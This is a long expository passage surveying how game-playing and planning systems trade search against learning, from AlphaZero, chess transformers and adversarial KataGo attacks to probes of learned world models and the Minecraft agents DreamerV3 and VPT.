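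1. Starting from the current position, choose the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)), and continue in this way until reaching a position not yet in the tree.
2. Run the network once on that position, to get a probability for each of its moves and an estimate of who will win.
3. Add the position to the tree.
4. Go back along the path, adding one to each N and updating each Q with the new estimate.

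After a set number of repetitions, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.08, untried moves have a Q of zero, and the constant in U is 1. The search tries A first. If A keeps leading to slightly bad positions, with an average value of −0.1, its score falls from 0.6 to 0.2, 0.1 and then 0.05. The search then tries B, whose score is still 0.08. A misleading policy therefore wastes a few tries, but the search can recover as long as the value estimates are right.

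The same search also produces the training data. The program plays against itself and records, for each position, the search's move probabilities π and the eventual result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities p and value v to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term shrinks as the network predicts winners better, and the second as its first impressions get closer to the conclusions of the search. The next round of search starts from those better impressions and reaches further in the same time. In this way, the network gradually learns to give at once an answer that used to take 1,600 repetitions.

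### AlphaGo Zero with the search switched off

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games. After 40 days of training and 29 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. When it played the move its network ranked highest, without search, its rating was 3,055.

A gap of 2,130 points implies that the version without search would win about one game in 200,000. Nobody measured that rate directly, because ratings this far apart are linked through games against opponents of intermediate strength. Even without search, the network was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which had a rating of 3,144 and searched using 176 graphics processors.

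The network behind the 3,055 figure learned from the search's own conclusions, so the figure doesn't show what learning can do without search. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human expert games instead. It predicted experts' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it after training for less than a day.

### An exchange rate measured in Hex

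In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, varying the size of the network and the length of training. Small boards need so little compute that one researcher can run the experiment many times, and a program can reach perfect play on them, so the performance curves have a known end point.

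On each board, strength first stayed near that of random play, then rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation, and finally levelled off at perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the slope of the rise was the same for every board size, and that Neumann and Gros found similar curves for Connect Four and Pentago. These are *scaling laws*, fitted curves that predict performance from the amount of data, parameters or computation. Jones showed that curves from small boards also predict results on larger ones.

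Jones then varied how much the program searched during play. Search is a form of *test-time compute*, the computation used while deciding. With each tenfold increase in training computation, the program needed only about a fifteenth as much test-time compute to play equally well. This can't continue forever, because the program has to run its network at least once per move.

The exchange is worthwhile only if the program will make enough decisions. Suppose the original training used as much compute as playing a million moves. Training ten times as much adds the compute of nine million moves, then saves 14/15 of the compute on every move played, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 million moves. A chess website would reach that number quickly, but someone facing a decision that will come up only once would do better to search.

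In Hex, each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so going from a 3 by 3 board to a 9 by 9 board took roughly 7^6, or about 118,000, times as much. Over the same range, the number of ways to fill the board with black stones, white stones and empty cells grows by a factor of 3^72, or about 2 × 10^34. Learning avoided nearly all of that growth, which is strong evidence that a learned representation can keep computation manageable in an environment with far too many states to list.

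The computation required still grew exponentially with the width of the board. If the trend continued, a 13 by 13 board would need about 2,400 times the computation of a 9 by 9 one. Enlarging a Hex board is also an unusually easy way to make a problem larger, since it adds cells but no new kinds of fact. Jones's curves don't show how much more computation would be needed to account for the weather, a sick neighbour or a changed delivery policy.

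### Chess at grandmaster level without explicit search

*Amortized planning* means doing the computation for planning in advance and reusing the results in many later decisions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested the limits of this approach in chess. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, they ran the chess engine Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds to estimate the percentage chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, called action values.

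They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict these values. A network receives one possible move and a 77-character description of the position, and it predicts which of 128 bands the winning chance falls into. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest predicted value, without working out the opponent's replies.

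The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against humans, which is grandmaster level. In games mostly against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons: ratings in the two groups of players are poorly matched, humans resign lost positions while programs play on, and programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network played almost entirely without search. The exception was when it gave all of its top five moves a winning chance above 99%. The researchers then had Stockfish check these estimates and, if it confirmed them, choose the move, because the network would otherwise switch between different ways of winning and sometimes fail to finish the game.

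The paper compares its networks with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. In the table, "network alone" means scoring the position after each legal move and looking no further. Ratings come from a tournament among the programs.

| Program | Rating, network alone | Rating with search | Puzzles solved, network alone | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
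| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | none | 88.9% | none |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | none | 94.5% | none |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | none | 95.4% | none |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | none | 2711 | none | 99.8% |

In chess, search added between 440 and 480 points to the ratings of the two programs tested with and without it. This is much less than in Go, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because top-level chess has many draws, which reduce rating differences.

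The transformer decides quickly because Stockfish had already done the searching. Labelling the positions took about 8,864 days of engine time, or roughly 24 years on one machine. Ruoss and colleagues timed the largest network at about 0.06 seconds per move and the Stockfish set-up that produced the labels at 1.5 seconds. At that rate, the network would have to play about 520 million moves to save as much time as the labelling took, not counting training, and it would still be the weaker player. The researchers have released the labels, so other people can reuse them.

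### What size, data and design contributed

Only 1.33% of the chess puzzles started from a position in the training set, so the networks' high puzzle scores show that they generalise to new positions, at least those from ordinary games.

Increasing the model from 9 to 136 million parameters raised its tournament rating by 234 points, or about 60 per doubling. The next doubling, to 270 million, added 40. At those rates, matching the Stockfish set-up that produced the labels would take seven to ten more doublings, and the rates might not hold. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether more scaling would be enough or a new idea is needed.

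The amount of data limited how much a bigger network could help. With only 10,000 training games, networks of 7 million parameters or more started to memorise their examples and did worse on new ones. With 100,000 games the problem disappeared, and with a million, scores rose further at every network size.

The variety of the data seems to have mattered even more. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained one network on each distinct position equally often and another on positions as often as they occur in human games, so that it saw common openings many times. The first solved 83.3% of puzzles and the second 49.9%. By contrast, giving Stockfish ten times longer to compute each label made almost no difference. For a system that must cope with unfamiliar situations, many different examples with rough labels may be more useful than repeated examples with excellent ones.

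Depth also affected how many puzzles the networks solved. Among networks with the same number of parameters, those with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, those with four 40.5%, eight 79.5% and sixteen 81.3%. Thirty-two layers brought no further gain. Each layer adds a step of computation, so a deep network could in principle do some lookahead internally, and researchers have found signs of this in a trained chess network.

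Better design can also reduce how large a network needs to be. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a transformer that can learn a separate relationship for each pair of squares. This suits chess because a bishop may matter more to a distant square on its diagonal than to the square beside it. In a small version of the network, the change improved move prediction by 1.83 percentage points over a standard design, while doubling the network's size improved it by about 1.5 points.

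Monroe and Chalmers' largest network slightly exceeded the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' best one, with about 30 times less computation per move. Most of the saving comes from ranking all the moves in one run, whereas Ruoss and colleagues' network needs a separate run for each legal move, and Monroe and Chalmers assume about 20 of those. A single run takes only about 1.7 times less computation. It is still impressive that ranking the moves in one run worked so well. But people chose the change because they knew how chess pieces move, so it is weaker evidence on the relevance test than a general-purpose network finding the same structure would be.

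Monroe and Chalmers give some examples of learning succeeding where search failed. In one game, Leela Chess Zero, using a transformer they had trained, was losing to Stockfish and built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break through. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated its own side as clearly winning, and it continued to do so for more than 100 moves. The largest transformer gave a 76% chance of a draw without any search and put 93% of its move probability on the one move that held the position. The general shape of the position showed that the attack was hopeless, but Stockfish's search didn't reach any capture or checkmate that would have revealed this.

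In another example, the transformer's highest-probability move trapped a white rook. When Monroe and Chalmers removed one white pawn so that the trap no longer worked, the move's probability fell from 37% to under 5%. The network had evidently learned, without explicit instruction, that this pawn mattered here. Monroe and Chalmers picked these positions as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the network gets such details right.

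### Chess positions unlike the training data

The strongest results so far come from positions that resemble the training games. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a network on *out-of-distribution* positions, meaning positions unlike its training data. They trained a transformer of 270 million parameters on Stockfish's best moves from Ruoss and colleagues' dataset, after removing every position with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They also let the network choose illegal moves, to see whether it had learned the rules.

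The model had learned the rules well. All its moves were legal in ordinary test positions, and about 97% were legal in positions with the sets of pieces excluded from training. On extreme boards, with up to fifteen white knights and four white rooks, 90% were legal. In unusual puzzles, its only illegal moves came from moving a pinned piece, which exposed the king to attack. It made that mistake in 4 of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece.

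The network had more trouble finding good moves than legal ones. It chose Stockfish's top move in 56% of ordinary positions, about 30% of positions with excluded sets of pieces, and 2% of the extreme boards. But it did almost as well in puzzles with unusual pieces as in ordinary puzzles, choosing Stockfish's top move in 68% of the former and 71% of the latter. Puzzles have one clearly best move, which may make it easier to find. Many other positions have several good moves, so a network can play them well without matching Stockfish.

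Whole games are a more demanding test. Chess960 is chess with the back-row pieces shuffled at the start. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network was 115 rating points above level 2 in ordinary chess but 124 points below it in Chess960. But on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were about the same, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues think this is because human players also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so the shuffle hurts them too. Ratings against people can therefore hide that the network plays worse from unfamiliar positions, which games against a search engine can reveal.

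The network struggled more with Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. It finished last in that tournament, although it won 107 of its 500 games and made legal moves about 96% of the time. It did better as Black than as White, perhaps because capturing pieces is usually a good idea in normal chess too.

This player was much weaker than the one rated 2895, so the exact numbers may not apply to the stronger player. But the pattern is probably more general. Knowledge of how pieces move transferred well to new situations, while knowledge of which plans work transferred only partly.

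Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because it is built to pursue checkmate and White has no king. The researchers had to use a version that programmers had modified to include the rules of chess variants. Search can handle a changed game only after somebody has described the change. The transformer kept playing without such a description, which counts in favour of learned representations even though it mostly lost.

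### Beating superhuman Go programs with bad Go

Random changes to a game may miss a program's worst weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for them by training a program solely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Their program was otherwise weak enough to lose to human amateurs.

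In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacking program's most effective trick is to let KataGo surround one of the attacker's groups with a ring of stones, and then to surround that ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large number of stones at once. The trick also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

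KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, and strong players seldom build such rings, so its training presumably gave it little practice in judging them. Search doesn't easily fix this because it relies on the same value estimate at the end of every line it examines, so every line looks fine unless the search reaches the capture. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

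*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the attack: training on hand-made examples of such positions, training repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were further variations on the loop. The programs had learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea behind them, which a human player can grasp after seeing it once or twice.

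The attack on KataGo exposed a serious gap in what the program had learned, despite its enormous amount of practice in a game with a short list of fixed rules. The gap was not apparent from its normal results. It would be surprising if systems trained in messier environments had fewer such gaps. The attack is an unfair test of average performance, because the attackers could practise against a copy of KataGo for as long as they needed, and a parcel delivery system, for example, will rarely face an opponent with that advantage. KataGo remains superhuman against ordinary opponents.

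### What the rules of a game give away

AlphaZero started without human games, but it had the rules, which gave it an exact simulator. (MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model instead.) The rules also determined the winner. A delivery robot has no comparable rule for deciding whether leaving insulin in the shade for an hour was a success.

A program can also play an almost unlimited number of games. A robot making one delivery every ten minutes, day and night, would need about 550 years to match AlphaGo Zero's 29 million practice games. The transformers trained on Stockfish's labels avoided most of this practice by copying an expert, but that works only where an expert already exists. Delivery robots have no equivalent of Stockfish that can score every possible action at a front door in 50 milliseconds.

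Games test only a limited form of the ability to judge what is relevant. The chess networks learned on their own to recognize when a particular pawn mattered or an attack would fail. That is an achievement, but everything that could matter was in the 77 characters they received. They never had to discover that the description lacked an important fact and go to find it, as the robot must if there is a note about wasps on the door.

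Trading search for training also depends on the game staying the same. Silver and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that systems with very strong specific skills were "often failing when presented with even slightly modified tasks". After a rule change like those in SAIL-ON, a search program needs only a description of the new rule, whereas a network trained on years of search under the old rules needs new examples. In an open environment the robot may have neither, because nobody announces the new rule and its first example may be a parcel it has already mishandled.

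## What trained networks represent about their environments

A network that plays good moves or gives good directions may have learned how its environment works, or it may have learned many shortcuts that happen to give the right answers in familiar situations. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two, but the difference matters for coverage because shortcuts tend to fail when something changes.

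*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives an example in which an ordinary test, checking whether a program's moves are legal, shows little about whether the program tracks the board. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of board states, because columns are rarely full.

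Many studies use a *probe*, a small model trained to read some fact from a network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers use two other methods to find out more. One is to change the activations and see whether the output changes as it should. The other is to test whether the network treats equivalent states alike and different states differently, which checks its behavior for the kind of merging that bisimulation defines.

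### Look-ahead inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used interventions to study the network in Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not, since these were more likely to require looking ahead.

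In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though nothing moves to h4 until two turns later. Researchers tested this by running the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board with a different best move. They copied the activations for a single square and layer from the second run into the first, a technique called *activation patching*.

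Across the puzzles, patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a single number that controls how much information passes from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%. A probe trained on the network predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one trained on a network with random weights.

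This is good evidence of look-ahead because the interventions changed the network's choice. But the researchers chose hard puzzles that the network solved and followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this depends heavily on the position.

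Look-ahead should help a network handle positions unlike any it has seen, because it can work out the consequences of moves. However, the network's final output doesn't always reflect what it works out. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed each layer's activations directly to the output stage to see which move that layer favoured. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output was a different move.

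The look-ahead still worked in these unsolved puzzles, where a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the last layers favoured safe moves, and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led the network to solve 519 more and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

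The researchers also ran the search that produces the network's training data on these positions. The search put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move, so training on such positions would have taught the network the right answer. The network seems to have applied the caution that usually makes sense in ordinary games to unusual positions where it was a mistake. It had found the solution but still failed because its training data covered too few of these positions.

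### Tracing a decision in BT4

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each contributes to many computations, so they trained substitutes for the network's components that rebuild the components' outputs from 16,384 features, with only 30 active on any square. Many of these features correspond to something a chess player would recognise, such as an enemy knight or a square that a rook defends. The researchers suppressed one feature at a time to trace its effect on later features and the final move.

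In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. A white bishop on d3 supports the queen, and Black's rook can't defend h7 because a knight is in the way. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced three influences on that choice:

- Three features carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection lowered the probability of checkmate to 23.4%, and reversing the features' contribution lowered it to 0.7%.
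- Another feature marks squares that the black rook defends. Copying it onto h7, as if the rook defended that square, lowered the probability to 9.3%.
- White's own pawn on g2 has no bearing on a move that ends the game. Yet removing it from the board raised the probability to 91.7%, and suppressing only the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%.

The bishop and rook results show the network using relevant facts correctly. The g2 pawn is irrelevant but still affects the network, as if the colour of a neighbour's car had changed where the robot left a parcel. However, this is one position, and the substitutes only approximate the network. For the components they reproduce least well, they explain somewhat over 60% of the variation in outputs.

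Lin and colleagues also measured how often BT4 solved checkmate puzzles without search. They used 20,000 puzzles of each length up to four moves and 5,000 puzzles of the longest length.

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

A five-move checkmate takes nine turns, counting Black's replies. With 30 legal moves per turn, a brute-force search would have to consider about 2 × 10^13 sequences, so it is impressive that the network solves 71% of these puzzles when run only once per puzzle. However, its error rate rises from 0.4% to 29.3% as the checkmates get longer. Longer puzzles may be harder in other ways too, but high accuracy on short plans is weak evidence that a network can handle long ones.

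### Taxi directions without a coherent map

Vafa and colleagues applied the equivalence tests to taxi directions in Manhattan. They took start and end points from real taxi rides, computed routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers to predict the next direction without giving them the map.

The model trained on shortest routes did very well by the usual measures. It found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of start and end points absent from training, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations with 91% accuracy.

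Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination have the same legal routes ahead, even if they arrived by different streets. The *compression* test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations for both. The *distinction* test checks whether the model recognises continuations that are legal from one of two different states but not the other. A perfect model scores 1 on both tests.

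The researchers also forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The last four columns show how often the model completed a valid route despite these detours.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
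| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest after random changes to street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Routes in the shortest-route training data averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step would affect only about a third of routes. The success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that the model failed on most routes with a detour. Closed streets are ordinary for drivers, so this is very poor coverage.

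The model trained on random wandering handled detours far better, presumably because it had often seen taxis in odd places relative to their destinations. It also had more data and a larger network than the shortest-route model. But the model in the middle row had the same larger network and about ten times as many training routes as the shortest-route model, and it handled detours no better. The variety of routes therefore probably mattered more than their number, as the variety of positions did in Ruoss and colleagues' chess experiments.

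Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. They kept the intersections in their true places and used real streets wherever the directions allowed, but the maps still contained flyovers and streets running in impossible directions. For comparison, they added random errors to correct directions, matching the error rate of the model trained on random walks. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors alone do not explain the flaws in the model's map.

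The incoherent map in the main comparison came from the model trained on random wandering, and that model handled detours well. A model with an incoherent map can therefore still handle at least one kind of change. The distinction scores match the detour results better than the map's overall appearance does.

The same pattern appeared in Othello, a board game in which players place discs to capture their opponent's. A model trained on championship games failed immediately when the researchers forced unusual moves, while one trained on synthetic games kept making legal moves almost perfectly.

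### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton explained those orbits with a law of gravity that could also answer many other questions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

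They trained it on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit. The researchers then gave it further training to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its answers. According to Newton, the force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even include the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law in every sample when the researchers used a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

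They also ran a more general test, which they call an *inductive bias probe*. They retrained the network separately on 100 small datasets, each containing 100 examples of a quantity calculated from the true state. If the network had learned to organise orbits by that state, it should then have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, it often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

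Results from Othello suggest that such models learn which moves are legal rather than the full state of the board. When researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real board. Boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable when a network only has to predict a legal move, but not when it has to predict which player has more discs. Networks that did better on the inductive bias probe also did better on new tasks of this second kind.

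This fits the theorem that an agent needs a world model to achieve many long goals, but not necessarily to achieve a narrow range of them. The orbit model had only one task. Its accuracy shows that it handles new solar systems from the same simulator well, but not that it can answer new questions about them.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the model's design caused the problem. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially represented each bin with unrelated random numbers, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a model can't calculate gravity without an accurate measure of distance.

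In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues fitted a scaling law for the error in this learned map of positions:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^−1.15 × V^1.33,

where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate. In larger experiments, the benefit of more data also slowed markedly.

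The transformer did better when it was given the coordinates directly and trained on inputs with added noise. The noise made it less sensitive to its own small errors. With a long history of positions, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When it was restricted to the most recent positions, it learned internal representations of Newtonian forces.

This is strong evidence that transformers can learn such laws. But the researchers used a simplified dataset with one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and they knew in advance that Newton's law needs only the recent past. In an open environment, nobody knows how much history matters. A delivery robot restricted to the last minute of its history would forget an instruction from that morning. The design therefore improves what the network learns partly because people decided beforehand how much history it needs.

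### Could the tests be missing a sound representation?

A failed probe may mean that researchers looked for the right information in the wrong form. Vafa and colleagues note in the orbit study that probes of Othello networks give different results depending on whether researchers label discs as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent. Liu and colleagues also accept that the orbit model might store positions in a form that a linear probe can't read.

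The inductive bias probe avoids part of this problem in games with a finite number of states, because it depends only on whether two states are the same. The objection applies more strongly to the orbit study, where the researchers generated the test quantities from Newton's variables. A network might instead represent the size and shape of an ellipse and the planet's position on it. That could be a sound description of the orbit, but 100 examples might be too few to learn how to convert it into Newton's terms. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that having to specify a world model in advance is a limitation.

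This concern is realistic. On the chess puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, the network contained correct solutions that didn't appear in its output. A modest intervention recovered most of them, which was probably much easier than teaching the network to solve the puzzles from scratch. If other networks have similar hidden abilities, some coverage failures may be easy to repair.

The objection is much weaker against the detour results. Even if the taxi model contained a good map in some unexpected form, it still gave invalid directions after a forced turn. The probe's 91% accuracy in reading the taxi's location did not indicate that the model would fail this way. For someone deciding whether to rely on a network in unfamiliar conditions, a test that changes the conditions is therefore better evidence than a probe.

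## Agents in large video-game worlds

Minecraft, where players dig and build in a world made of blocks, generates a new landscape for each game, and NetHack, an old text-based adventure, generates a new dungeon. An agent can't memorise the map, and it can't rewind the game to see where another action would have led. Agents for such games therefore either plan inside a model they have learned or don't search at all.

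### Searching inside a learned model

AlphaZero needed the rules of a game to work out which position follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's search but learns a replacement for the rules. The search takes place among *latent states*, lists of numbers that a network computes from what it observes. MuZero has three learned functions:

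- The encoder, s = h(o), turns an observation o, such as an Atari screen, into a latent state s.
- The dynamics function, (r, s′) = g(s, a), predicts the reward r and the next latent state s′ after an action a.
- The prediction function, (p, v) = f(s), gives a probability for each action and a value estimate.

To choose a move, MuZero encodes the current screen and runs AlphaZero's search, using its learned model g wherever AlphaZero applies the rules. It doesn't need to predict future screens. After acting, it encodes the new screen and searches again, so mistakes in the model don't carry over from one move to the next.

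MuZero trains on recorded stretches of play, applying g to each action it took in turn. It adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards match the ones it received, the values match how the game turned out, and the action probabilities match the results of its searches. The latent state only has to support those predictions. If two screens lead to the same rewards and call for the same actions, training doesn't push the network to represent them differently, so MuZero learns something loosely similar to bisimulation. The learned rules may differ from the game's real ones, as long as planning with them works.

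MuZero outperformed earlier programs on Atari games and remained superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. But the information its learned representation keeps depends on past rewards, so a delivery robot trained the same way would ignore insulin labels if no delivery in its training had gone wrong because of a label.

### Practising in imagination

The Dreamer programs do their planning before they act. They practise inside a learned model, and when they play, they simply follow the resulting policy. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3, which repeats four steps as it gathers experience:

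1. An encoder turns each image into a compact code, and a second network carries a summary of the past from step to step.
2. The world model learns to predict the next code and the reward from that summary and the chosen action.
3. Starting from situations it has really met, the program imagines about 15 further steps. The policy picks the actions and the world model supplies the consequences, as codes and not as pictures.
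4. A value network learns to estimate the total reward to come, and the policy learns to prefer actions that turn out better than expected.

The target for the value network at step t, leaving aside the end of a game, is

R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1}],

where r is the predicted reward and v the network's current estimate. At the last imagined step, R is simply v. The estimate thus stands in for everything beyond the fifteenth step, just as Shannon's formula did at the ends of his tree.

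The discount γ is 0.997 per step. Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of an immediate one. A goal that takes twenty minutes to reach has almost no effect on the agent's early decisions unless there are smaller rewards along the way.

DreamerV3 trains its codes to hold enough information to rebuild the whole image and predict rewards. Another training term, with a tenth of the weight, makes the codes easier for the model to predict from the previous step, so random flicker tends to drop out. Taken too far, this would produce codes that are perfectly predictable because they contain nothing, the same collapse that Bagatella and colleagues had to prevent in their maze planner. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch the term off once the mismatch between the prediction and the code falls below about 1.44 bits.

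They also tested which of these signals the program needs by preventing one at a time from shaping the codes. Across 14 varied tasks, performance depended mostly on rebuilding the image and much less on predicting rewards and values. This is nearly the reverse of MuZero's design. It is encouraging for open environments because such a representation can keep a fact before anyone knows whether it matters. A robot would still have the insulin label in its code when a reward first depended on it. But its code would also include irrelevant details like the blue car, and in a big enough world these would take up a lot of capacity.

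### StarCraft and Dota 2 without search

Before world models reached games of this size, two systems showed that a policy could handle an enormous number of actions without search. When DeepMind and the game's publisher released their StarCraft II research interface in 2017, standard learning methods reached only novice level, and only on small practice games, according to *StarCraft II*. One of the two systems, DeepMind's AlphaStar, later ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. It did so without any search-based planning, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a survey of game-playing methods for military simulations.

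AlphaStar instead needed a great deal of practice. Each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft during 14 days of training, about 5,000 times faster than real time. Reinforcement learning alone produced strong play, but AlphaStar reached the top rank only when it began by imitating people. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) adds that the designers gave the policy a summary of each human player's first 20 buildings and units to guide its opening strategy. They trained a separate agent for each of the game's three races, and used other agents to find weaknesses in the main ones. All of them acted through an interface made for StarCraft.

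OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2 in its full five-against-five format. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes its 2019 match against OG, the reigning world champions, and a public event where anyone could play against it. OpenAI Five beat OG after ten months of training, but both teams could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. The restriction matters because each hero adds new combinations that the policy has to practise. Both systems needed little enough computation to make decisions during play, but people had narrowed the range of situations the systems had to handle.

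### Learning to find diamonds

Minecraft became the standard test of long tasks. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a stone pickaxe, smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. In one common interface, the agent controls 23 keys and 121 possible mouse movements, which gives about a billion combinations per step and 10^216,000 sequences over the whole task.

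Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, built the first agent to craft diamond tools in Minecraft using a mouse and keyboard. Contractors recorded about 2,500 hours of play and every key press. The researchers trained a network to infer key presses from the video, then used it to label 270,000 hours of Minecraft footage from the internet. A second network learned to imitate the players in that footage, then improved through 194,000 hours of its own play.

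The agent needed the extra play to get past the start of the task. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested a version that had only imitated people, using thirty-one years of examples. That version collected logs in 84% of games and made sticks in 53%, but it never made a wooden pickaxe in 1,000 games.

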